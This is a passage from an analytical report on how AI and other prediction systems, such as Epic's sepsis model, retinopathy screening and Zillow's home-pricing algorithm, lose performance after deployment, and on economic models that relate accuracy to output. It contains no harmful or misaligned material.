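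| Kelly and colleagues | One answer and sixteen, best five models | 11 points | A stricter standard of success |
| *Schrödinger's Code Repository* | Original and altered code | 6.0 to 14.4 points | Code that may be harder to read |
| *Vibe Coding* | Older and newer benchmark, two models | 15.0 and 19.4 points | Harder tasks |

Average scores fell in every comparison. Where researchers compared rankings under changed cases, the better models mostly stayed ahead, with exceptions such as Argon. In OWE-Bench, the size of the gap depended much more on the type of task than on the model. All but one of the models had gaps between 10 and 22 points, while the gaps for individual tasks ranged from slightly below zero to 70 points.

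In the insurance example, a standard discount based on the published drops would be misleading. The claims system scored 94.2% before use. Subtracting OWE-Bench's 17.6-point drop gives 76.6%, but reducing the score by the same proportion as in OWE-Bench, about two-fifths, gives 56%. Applying RealSWE's relative loss of 13.6% gives 81.4%. The system's accuracy in use was 87.0% before the rules changed, higher than all three estimates. To forecast that figure, the insurer would have to use its own files to estimate the share of novel claims and the system's accuracy on them.

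## How far have prediction systems in medicine, lending and housing fallen below theirs?

Most of the evidence on language models comes from comparing one test with another. Hospitals, banks and property firms have used older kinds of prediction system for longer, and in a few cases outsiders have compared a system's results in use with its developer's figures. These systems produce a risk score or a price, so their mistakes are easier to count than a language model's.

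### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. A high score triggers an alert to staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

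The model sent alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight patients to find one case. Doctors were already treating many of the patients with sepsis whom it flagged. The model caught 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

Much of the gap arose because Epic and researchers at the University of Michigan labelled sepsis cases differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which, like the surgical ink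 on the skin-lesion photographs, appear only once a doctor already suspects the disease.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition. The two figures measure different things, so the difference of 13 to 20 points is not purely a deployment gap. But hospitals buy the model to learn of sepsis before their doctors do, and the Michigan figure is the better measure of how well it does that.

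Covariate shift probably contributed too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. In sicker patients, sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems.

Michigan's result was in line with *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65. The review found a much smaller gap for Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, which had an AUC of 0.70 in outside studies, compared with the 0.73 Epic reported. This is probably in part because hospitals record readmissions as dated events, so there is less room to disagree about whether one occurred than about whether a patient had sepsis.

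### What the second version achieved

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it in live use through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

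| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version. Of the four sites, only Michigan fell below that range, by one point, so on this measure the deployment gap had almost disappeared. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. Fine-tuning may explain part of the improvement, because it brings the training distribution closer to the deployment distribution. But all four sites had fine-tuned the model, so nobody can separate that effect from that of a better design.

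The AUC also depends only on how the model ranks patients within one hospital, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen at one hospital will work at another. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of the cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases.

Some output is lost because the model can't reliably score every case. In the first hour it needs a blood count to give a reliable score, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

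False alarms remain the main problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a separate study of the new version, found an AUC of 0.86 when it judged each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when it judged every score separately. Both figures come from the same patients, so the 24-point difference is not due to distribution shift. The lower figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert, and it corresponds to about 24 false alerts for every true one.

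An alert can also affect whether a patient is counted as having sepsis. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counts only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, so some false alarms could count as successes. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier ones after the new version was introduced, so this effect was probably small. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, so the model's realised output is still unknown. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

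### Scans from another hospital

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 medical imaging algorithms that researchers had tested both on images from the hospital that supplied their training data and on images from elsewhere. Performance fell on the outside images for 81% of the algorithms. About half (49%) lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 24% lost at least 0.10.

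Most of the loss is probably due to covariate shift, since another hospital has different scanners and patients. The losses are smaller than the sepsis model's, and roughly a fifth of the algorithms showed no loss. However, these were mainly tests on stored images, so they don't show what happens when staff have to take the images and act on the results.

Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of reading breast scans in a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. In one group, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and decided whether a scan needed one reader or two. The AI-supported group had 29% more cancers detected and 44% fewer readings. These results tell a clinic how many cancers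 the system finds and how much work that takes. They don't give a deployment gap, because the trial compared the system with ordinary practice rather than with an earlier test score.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had matched specialists on stored photographs but produced less output in clinics, mainly because it rejected cases. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied its use at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not fully darken.

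In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses gave it because they were too poor to grade reliably. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, sometimes on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Nurses also spent time retaking photographs, and slow internet connections added to the delays. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened from 200 to 100.

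The clinics' photographs were darker and more blurred than the training images, which is covariate shift. The quality check rejected images that the system might have misread, and this created extra work. Rejecting them is probably safer for patients, but a score that covers only the accepted images omits the rejections and the extra work.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's screening programme. On the images that the system accepted, it was right 94.7% of the time, against 93.5% for the specialists who checked its work, and it found a larger share of the serious cases. A clinic planning its staffing would also need to know what share of images the system rejects.

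### Bank models in 2020

The pandemic changed almost every bank's cases at the same time. The Bank of England's August 2020 survey about models covered 32 UK banks (Central Banking, *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*). About 35% of them said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*).

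They suggest that the likely causes were large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers pause their payments. In their account, the pandemic changed both the data and the relationships within it. Unemployment brought banks more applicants who had recently lost their income, which is covariate shift. Forbearance can cause concept shift. Before 2020 a clean payment record suggested that a borrower could afford the loan, but during forbearance a borrower with no income could have the same record.

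Fraud detection faces a similar problem. A model that looks for unusual payments may flag a customer who has always bought groceries in person and suddenly orders everything online. The payment is genuine, but the bank blocks it or pays someone to check it. A large part of these systems' value comes from reducing such false alarms. One large UK bank had used machine learning to cut false alarms about money laundering by 70%. The survey has no results on how fraud models performed in 2020, so we can't tell from it how much of any such gain banks lost.

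The survey also didn't measure how far accuracy fell in any kind of model, and Bholat and colleagues warn that the answers don't show the effect on banks' finances. The only loss it directly points to is the labour banks needed to recalibrate their models. Banks may also have made wrong lending decisions or wrongly refused customers, but a survey of this kind would not detect those errors.

Government support may have hidden some of the errors. Under the UK's Bounce Back Loan scheme, firms could borrow without a credit assessment, and loans made that way could not expose errors in a credit model. The state also guaranteed the whole loan, so banks had less to lose from a default.

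Half of the banks surveyed expected machine learning to become more important because of the pandemic, and none expected it to become less important. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* called for more continuous monitoring, since a one-off test before use cannot detect a later change. Such monitoring may be harder for small banks, which were buying more of their models from outside suppliers and may know less about how those models work. If many banks buy the same model, they may also make the same mistakes at the same time.

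### Zillow Offers

The most expensive of these cases is Zillow Offers. Zillow, which runs US property websites, started the business in 2018 to buy homes directly from their owners, renovate them lightly and resell them. An algorithm and a team of analysts set the offers. Zillow planned to make money from fees and quick resales, and needed to predict each home's price three to six months ahead. It closed the business in November 2021 and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

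Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. Zillow (2022) reported that the eventual inventory losses were lower than expected, but the segment that contained the home-buying business still lost $881 million before tax in 2021. Not all of that loss came from bad prices, since the segment had also lost $320 million in 2020 and the 2021 figure includes interest and the cost of closing the business.

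Zillow blamed its forecasts for missing its profit target. Chief executive Rich Barton told investors that the company had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on each quarter's homes, a plan it had tested on historical data and in simulations (Zillow, 2021). Instead it made 5.8% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. According to the court record, Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. At that price, the target allowed a gain or loss of up to $8,000 per home, while a 7% loss is $28,000.

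This is concept shift, because the same house would sell a few months later for a different price than past data implied. Prices had risen at an unprecedented rate, and then the market cooled. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures showing that the number of homes sold in the $250,000 to $500,000 price range was 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but that this growth later slowed to about 3%.

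#### Sellers who knew more than the algorithm

Before the closure, the economic study *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) had identified a different weakness in Zillow and its rivals, which the industry calls iBuyers. These companies attract sellers by making an offer within hours. In that time an algorithm can't learn about problems the owner already knows about, such as a noisy neighbour or a damp basement.

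Suppose 100 homes have the same description in a company's pricing algorithm. Half are worth $420,000 and half $380,000. The company offers the algorithm's estimate of $400,000 for each, which is exactly right on average. The owners of the better homes refuse and the others accept, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. This is *adverse selection*, and an accuracy test on all 100 homes would not reveal it. The company's offer has caused a concept shift, because the right price for the same description is lower among the homes it buys than among all 100.

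The data are consistent with adverse selection. iBuyers avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to price with a simple statistical model, and the harder homes they did buy earned the lowest returns. In a simulation, Buchak and colleagues removed the companies' ability to tell good homes from bad ones that looked the same. The companies' market share fell from about 5% to just over 1%, because they had to make lower offers and fewer owners accepted. Adverse selection can therefore reduce output by preventing purchases as well as by causing losses on completed ones. Zillow bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked it for an offer.

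In the simulation, a very fast market also makes the problem worse. When any good house sells within days, its owner has little reason to accept a discount from an iBuyer. Amit Seru, one of the economists, applied this to Zillow in an interview in *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), arguing that the company had started buying unusual homes that its rivals avoided and had bid more for standard ones than its own model predicted they were worth.

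#### Managers and contractors

Shareholders who sued Zillow also blamed its managers, according to the *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024). Zillow was falling behind its competitors and wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month. The shareholders alleged that it began a programme called Project Ketchup, in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7%. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter.

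An increase of that size would be enough to explain an average loss of 5% to 7%, even if the algorithm's own prices had been right. But 7% is the alleged maximum, and the order gives no average. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the manual increases until after the period covered by the lawsuit. The main dispute was therefore not whether the increases existed. No court has ruled on how much they cost, and the question may never go to trial, because Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

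The increases may have been a response to distribution shift. An algorithm trained on slower years would tend to offer too little in a fast-rising market, and sellers would reject its offers. Managers who corrected for this by hand would then overpay once growth slowed, unless they removed the correction in time.

Zillow also bought homes faster than it could repair and sell them. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Zillow cited shortages of labour and materials. The shareholders alleged that it had made the backlog worse by cutting contractors' pay, which led many to turn down work. Whatever the cause, repair delays add holding costs and require the company to forecast a home's price further ahead.

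Pressure to grow contributed to each of these problems. Jeremy Wacksman, Zillow's chief operating officer, told Fortune (2022) that buying and selling homes has such low margins that it can be profitable only on a massive scale. A smaller business could have kept to homes that were easy to price and stopped buying when contractors were busy.

The results of Opendoor, Zillow's larger rival, suggest that the market alone did not cause Zillow's losses. RISMedia reports that Opendoor earned around 11% per home sold in the same quarter, though the company acknowledged that rising prices had inflated the figure. The comparison is rough because Opendoor's figure covers homes it had already sold, while Zillow's forecast loss covers homes it still owned. Still, both companies faced the same change in prices, and only Zillow was closing its home-buying business.

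Most plausibly, forecasting errors started Zillow's losses, and the decisions to pay more and buy faster made them much larger. Adverse selection probably added to the losses, especially if Zillow did buy more unusual homes, but the data used by Buchak and colleagues ended in 2018, so their study could not measure this effect in 2021. To divide the loss between these causes, an outsider would need the algorithm's original price for each home, the amount that managers added, how long Zillow held the home and its sale price.

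## How does a drop in performance become a drop in output?

Zillow's margins were so thin that losing a few per cent on each home was ruinous. A business with wider margins could have absorbed such losses. To estimate the loss from a deployment gap, a firm needs to know both the size of the gap and how its output depends on performance.

### Output as a function of performance

A compact way to write the relationship is

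Y = g(a − δ).

Here Y is realised output, a is performance measured in testing, δ (delta) is the deployment gap, and g maps performance to output. This report uses its own notation to summarise several economic models, most of which have no term for δ.

If the gap is small, output falls by roughly δ times the slope of g at the tested performance. If the gap is larger, the loss also depends on any change in the slope between a and a − δ.

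Suppose the insurer's claims system saves $10 of staff time on each claim it decides correctly. Its accuracy was 94.2% in testing and 87.0% in use, and it fell to 85.5% after the insurer rewrote some policy terms. The table shows the value of 1,000 claims under four forms of g.

| Form of g | Test (94.2%) | In use, old rules (87.0%) | Loss from the test to the old rules | In use, new rules (85.5%) |
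|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to successes | $9,420 | $8,700 | 8% | $8,550 |
| Successes minus errors, at $50 per error | $6,520 | $2,200 | 66% | $1,300 |
| Minimum accuracy of 90% | $10,000 | $0 | 100% | $0 |
| Chain of ten steps | $5,500 | $2,480 | 55% | $2,090 |

The same 7.2-point drop in performance reduces expected output by anywhere from 8% to 100%. Economists also use other forms to relate performance to output. Some weight the time a tool saves by its success rate, some let firms substitute between tasks, and some make productivity the inverse of a model's loss.

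### When errors cost money

Output is proportional to the number of successes when a wrong answer is useless but harmless. For example, staff might see at once that the system has misread a claim and decide the claim themselves, so the insurer loses only the $10 it would have saved. Each percentage point of accuracy is then worth $100 per thousand claims.

Often nobody catches the error. Suppose each wrong decision costs $50 in mistaken payments, complaints and rework, and each right one saves $10. Replacing a wrong decision with a right one is then worth $60, so an extra percentage point of accuracy is worth $600 per 1,000 decisions.

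The output per claim is b × a − c × (1 − a), where a is accuracy, b is the gain from a success and c is the loss from an error. Output is positive only if accuracy exceeds c / (b + c), which is 83.3% here. The system's accuracy was about 11 points above this break-even level in testing, but less than 4 points above it in use. Because output is proportional to this margin, it fell by two-thirds.

The result is sensitive to the cost of an error. If an error cost only $10, the same drop in accuracy would reduce output by 16%. If it cost $100, the system would go from making $3,620 per thousand claims to losing $4,300.

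Forecasts of output can also be far less certain than forecasts of accuracy. A test of 1,000 claims gave an estimate of between 46% and 74% for the system's accuracy on novel claims. If output is proportional to successes, that range matters little, since the insurer would make between $8,350 and $9,050 per thousand claims. But if each error costs $50, it would make between $100 and $4,300.

Accuracy alone may not determine output, because some errors cost more than others. Novel claims account for 20 of the 58 errors per thousand claims in testing, but 100 of the 130 in use. If an error on a novel claim cost $100, perhaps because barns are expensive, the insurer would expect to make $5,520 per thousand claims and would instead lose $2,800. Distribution shift can therefore raise the average cost of an error as well as the number of errors.

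### A minimum accuracy

A firm that wants to replace its workers on a task may have no use for a system that performs below some minimum standard. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) built a model of automation around such a standard in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They identified 414 tasks in US businesses that computer vision might take over, such as checking products for defects, and surveyed people who knew the tasks about the accuracy each one required.

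In their model, a system below the required accuracy cannot replace the worker. A system that reaches it saves the full labour cost of the task, and further accuracy adds nothing. The insurer's output in testing is therefore $10,000 in this row of the table. The system makes some errors, but the model assumes that the replaced staff would make about as many.

The firm automates a task if the labour saved over five years is worth more than the system costs. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, but engineering a new system costs nearly $1.8 million. They estimate that automation would be worthwhile for tasks that make up 23% of the pay for vision work.

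Under this form of g, a gap does not reduce output until accuracy falls below the minimum. If the insurer's minimum were 85%, neither the move to the farming region nor the new policy terms would reduce its output. With a minimum of 90%, it loses all the output from the automated task, and if it discovers the gap only after deployment, it has also spent the development money. Across many tasks with different minimums, total output falls more gradually, since a given gap would push only some of the tasks below their minimum.

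The right minimum accuracy is not obvious. One threshold that Svanberg and colleagues use is the accuracy below which an employer would dismiss a worker. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary by some of the same researchers, describes the standard as the accuracy of the workers who do the task now. If the insurer's staff are right 94% of the time and would be dismissed below 90%, a system that is 92% accurate in use would meet the first standard but not the second.

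The researchers note that drift in the data after deployment can lower accuracy, so their model includes the cost of retraining the system once a year. Varying the frequency of retraining from never to every two months made relatively little difference to their results. But they assume that retraining is enough to keep the system at the required accuracy, so drift can never push it below the minimum in the model.

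### A chain in which every step must succeed

Some products are worth little unless every step in making them goes well. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Leaving out capital, the expected output of a firm with n workers, each doing one task, is

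E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB.

B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly, and each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after a worker does their task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always reduces the product's value by 5%.

Suppose handling a claim takes ten steps, the system is equally accurate on each, and one mistake makes the result worthless. At 94.2% accuracy per step, it handles 55% of claims correctly (0.942 to the power of 10), and at 87.0% it handles 25%. In general, if each of n steps becomes 1% less reliable, output falls by about n%.

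The loss is this large only if the gap affects every step. If the system does one step and people do the other nine as well as before, output falls by about 8%, the same as in the proportional case.

The calculation also relies on Kremer's assumption that mistakes at different steps are independent. That assumption is doubtful for the insurer, because a claim for hail damage to a barn is probably unfamiliar at most of the ten steps. If each claim were instead either familiar at every step or novel at every step, the system would complete 63% of claims in testing and 50% in use, a loss of 21% instead of 55%. The loss is smaller because errors cluster on the same claims, and a second mistake on a claim that has already failed does not reduce output further. Kelly and colleagues found this kind of clustering in language models.

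The position of a weak step can also matter. Kremer considers production in stages, where workers notice a mistake immediately and stop work on the spoiled item. A late mistake then wastes more work than an early one, so the most reliable workers do the last stages. In his example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands. For the same reason, a system that does badly on unfamiliar claims would waste less work at intake than at the final decision, provided someone notices its mistakes immediately.

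Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this kind of production to AI. In their model a worker divides a fixed amount of time between tasks, so automating one task leaves more time for the others. This changes the return to automating the remaining tasks, and a firm may have to automate several together or none, even when the quality of the machines improves smoothly. By the same logic, a modest deployment gap could make a whole bundle of automated tasks unprofitable. But workers with more time for the remaining tasks may do them better, which could offset part of the loss.

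In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model runs of consecutive steps that AI carries out by itself. They too find that productivity does not rise in proportion to the quality of the AI.

### Partial automation

A system that falls short of a worker's accuracy can still do part of the work. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, extend the model of Svanberg and colleagues to cover this. The firm chooses how accurate a system to build, and people do whatever work is left. In simplified notation, the cost of the task is

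cost = (1 − s × r(a)) × L + K(a).

L is the cost of doing the whole task by hand, and s is the share of the work that depends on vision. A system with accuracy a saves a share r(a) of that visual work and costs K(a) to build and run.

#### What accuracy costs

To estimate K(a), the researchers fine-tuned an image-recognition model in 80 different settings. They varied the number of categories from 2 to 500, along with the number of training images and the size of the model. They then fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's errors from the resources that went into it:

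H = eᵏ × (α/Dᵘ + β/Tᵛ + σ/Mʷ + G).

D is the amount of data, T is the number of training steps and M is the size of the model. The other symbols on the right are constants that depend on the number of categories. H is the model's cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The formula accounted for 96% of the variation in results that the researchers had not used to fit it.

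Adding more of any resource lowers H, but each addition lowers it by less. On a task with 500 categories, a small system saves 35% of the visual work. Using four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model twenty times larger raises the saving to 75%. With only two categories, the same increase raises the saving from 80% to 91%. Each further gain in accuracy therefore costs more as a system approaches the standard of a human worker.

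#### How much labour accuracy saves

In the model, the work consists of removing uncertainty about the right answer. For example, a biologist deciding which of eight equally likely species is in a photograph needs three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If a system narrows the choice to two species, only one question remains, so the system saves two-thirds of the work.

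The general formula is

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req),

with a maximum of 1. H_task is the uncertainty at the start and H_AI is what remains after the system has done its part. H_req is the uncertainty that remains when a person does the task to the usual standard, since people make mistakes too. The researchers asked 3,778 people about typical error rates in work they knew, and converted the answers into values of H_req.

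Tasks that combine many decisions need very high accuracy on each decision. Inspecting a light truck, for example, involves about 20 checks, such as whether there is enough oil. If the whole inspection has to be right 95% of the time, each check has to be right about 99.75% of the time.

Li and colleagues cite psychology experiments from the 1950s to support the link between uncertainty and working time. In those experiments, the time people took to choose rose linearly with uncertainty. The link may be weaker in office work. For example, a claims handler may have to read the whole file to settle the one question the system left open, in which case the system has saved very little time.

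As a rough illustration, we can put the insurer's figures into the equation that the researchers fitted to their image data. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be approved or refused, and the required accuracy is 94.2%. A system that is 87.0% accurate then saves about 80% of the work, so the insurer loses about $2,000 of the $10,000 it expected to save on a thousand claims. If the system saved nothing below 90% accuracy, the insurer would lose the full $10,000 saving.

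This milder result depends on people knowing how much work the system has left for them. If nobody notices that accuracy has dropped, nobody does the extra work and the errors reach customers. At $50 per error, the insurer then loses $4,320. Li and colleagues leave such costs out of their model and suggest adding them in future work.

#### The cheapest choice

The labour saving rises linearly as the system removes more uncertainty, while the cost rises ever more steeply. The firm should stop improving the system when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. If that happens before the system reaches the standard of a human worker, partial automation is the cheapest choice. If every improvement up to that standard saves more than it costs, the firm automates the visual work fully. If the total saving is too small to pay for the engineers, who cost about $3.5 million over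 five years, the firm automates nothing.

In the model, if each firm builds its own systems, it would be cost-effective to automate 10.8% of visual work, measured by labour cost. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. The 10.8% is lower than the 23% in the earlier paper, even though it includes partial automation. This is probably in part because Li and colleagues assume higher engineering costs and retraining six times a year instead of once.

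The results are very different when firms share a system. If one system served the whole economy, automation would be cost-effective for 99.6% of visual work, measured by labour cost, and nearly all of that would be full automation. Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the long-run outcome and not just a stage on the way to full automation, but their figures support this mainly for firms that pay for their own systems. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already sell shared language models, so the shared-system case may be the better guide to the long run.

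### Adding distribution shift to the cost of accuracy

None of these estimates includes a deployment gap. Li and colleagues trained the starting model on 500 of ImageNet's categories and used the other 500 to stand in for businesses' tasks, so the model had to adapt to new categories. But they measured its performance on held-out images of the same kind as the fine-tuning images. In the notation above, they measured a and assumed that δ was zero.

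Their model includes the cost of keeping a system up to date. Six times a year, the firm collects a new dataset as large as the original and retrains the system on it. Over five years, this brings the total cost of data to more than 25 times the cost of the first dataset. With this retraining, accuracy stays at the chosen level throughout. The model has no term for accuracy lost between retrainings, or for use in a new region where cases differ from the training data from day one.

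A firm that needs accuracy a in use, and expects accuracy to be δ lower in use than in testing, has to build a system that scores a + δ in testing. This raises its cost from K(a) to K(a + δ). Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the same gap adds more to the cost of an accurate system than to that of a mediocre one.

The formula that Svanberg and colleagues use for data gives a sense of the size. The number of training examples a system needs is proportional to

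(1 − a)^(−1/0.12),

so halving the error rate takes about 320 times as much data. Suppose the gap is two points. A firm that needs 80% accuracy in use has to cut the error rate in testing from 20% to 18%, which takes 2.4 times as much data. A firm that needs 90% has to cut it from 10% to 8%, which takes 6.4 times as much. At the default price in the model of Li and colleagues, about $6 per image including renewals, going from 100,000 images to 6.4 times as many would add about $3.4 million. This is nearly as much as the engineers cost.

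These figures are only rough guides, because the formula comes from systems that were at most 95% accurate and about 40% of the vision tasks need more than that. It also assumes that the gap stays the same as the test score rises. If the insurer wanted 94.2% accuracy in use and its gap stayed at 7.2 points, it would need a test score of 101.4%, which is impossible. The gap would probably shrink as the system improved, since Miller and colleagues found that image models with better test scores usually do better after a shift too.

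Adding more data of the old kind is also an inefficient way to close a gap. Another million claims from city drivers would do little to improve how the system handles barns, while a few thousand from the farming region might help a great deal. The cost of a gap therefore depends on whether the firm can get labelled cases from the place where it will use the system.

If the model included a performance gap, some tasks would move from full to partial automation and others from partial automation to none. Leaving the gap out probably biases the 10.8% estimate upward. But Li and colleagues also leave out some benefits, such as the value of being more accurate than a human worker, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

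### Measuring the effect on earnings

All these models assume a shape for g. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, instead measured more directly how much people earned when they worked with different language models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as evaluating supplier contracts. The average task took about 26 minutes. Merali randomly assigned each person to one of 13 models or to a control group without AI. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and $30 for one that experts graded 5 or higher out of 7.

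Access to a model raised base earnings from $0.69 to $1.24 per minute. With bonuses, earnings rose 146%, from $0.73 to $1.79 per minute. The average grade rose by only 18%, but better grades accounted for nearly half of the gain in earnings because pay doubled at a grade of 5. The payment rule in this experiment created a step in g at that grade, where a small change in quality was worth $15.

Better models mostly saved time. People using a model released a year later finished about 8% faster, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time by 6.3%. The quality of the models' unaided work also rose with computing power, but the quality of people's work with the models stayed about the same.

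Merali concludes that people aim for a certain standard and stop when they reach it. The payment rule may have encouraged this, since a grade of 7 paid no more than a 5. If people behave the same way at work, they would take longer with a weaker model, but the quality of their output would not fall much. The economic model of Li and colleagues is similar, in that people finish whatever the system leaves undone. But people could maintain quality only if they could tell where the weaker model had gone wrong.

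The experiment relates earnings to a model's release date and computing power, so a firm would still need to know how accurate each model was on these tasks to work out the output lost for each point of accuracy. The experiment also compares different models on the same tasks, whereas distribution shift changes the tasks while the model stays the same.

Merali's study compares two kinds of work, which is the closest it comes to testing a change of tasks. On analysis and writing, AI raised total earnings by $1.58 per minute. On tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 per minute, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Merali points out that participants had only a chat window with limited access to tools. The AI agents of 2026 can operate such software themselves, so they would probably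 narrow the difference.

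## How can a tool with a good average score fail on the tasks people bring to it?

In economic models of automation, an AI system usually has one level of accuracy for each task. In practice, a tool can answer one question correctly and get a very similar one wrong. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "jagged intelligence". Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats it as an information problem in which a user may know a tool's average score but not its reliability on the task at hand.

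### Tasks on a line

In Gans's model, every possible task is a point on a line, and similar tasks lie close together. For the insurer, the tasks could be barn claims ordered by the building's age, and the answer to each would be the right payout. The tool has the exact answer at some points, which Gans calls knowledge points. They are scattered at random along the line. Their density, λ (lambda), measures the tool's coverage, and the average distance between neighbours is 1/λ. The stretch between two neighbouring knowledge points is called a span here, to avoid confusion with the deployment gap.

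The right answers follow a Brownian motion, a continuous but very rough random path. The answers to two tasks a distance s apart differ by a random amount with mean zero and variance s. Nearby tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but a small step along the line can change the answer noticeably.

Between two knowledge points, the tool's best estimate lies on the straight line that joins the two known answers. If the span has length X and the task is a distance d from one end, the expected squared error is

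σ² = d(X − d) / X.

This is zero at a knowledge point and largest in the middle of the span, where it equals X/4. Its average over the span is X/2 − X/3, or X/6. The average is therefore higher for long spans than for short ones, even though the tool makes the best possible use of its knowledge points.

### The inspection paradox

Gans illustrates the main result with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

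0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A walker who can tolerate an average span of at most 6 metres is right to refuse the bridge, even though the engineer's average is within that limit. A random place on the bridge is more likely to be on a long span than a short one because long spans take up more room, so the average span the walker experiences is longer than the engineer's. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*.

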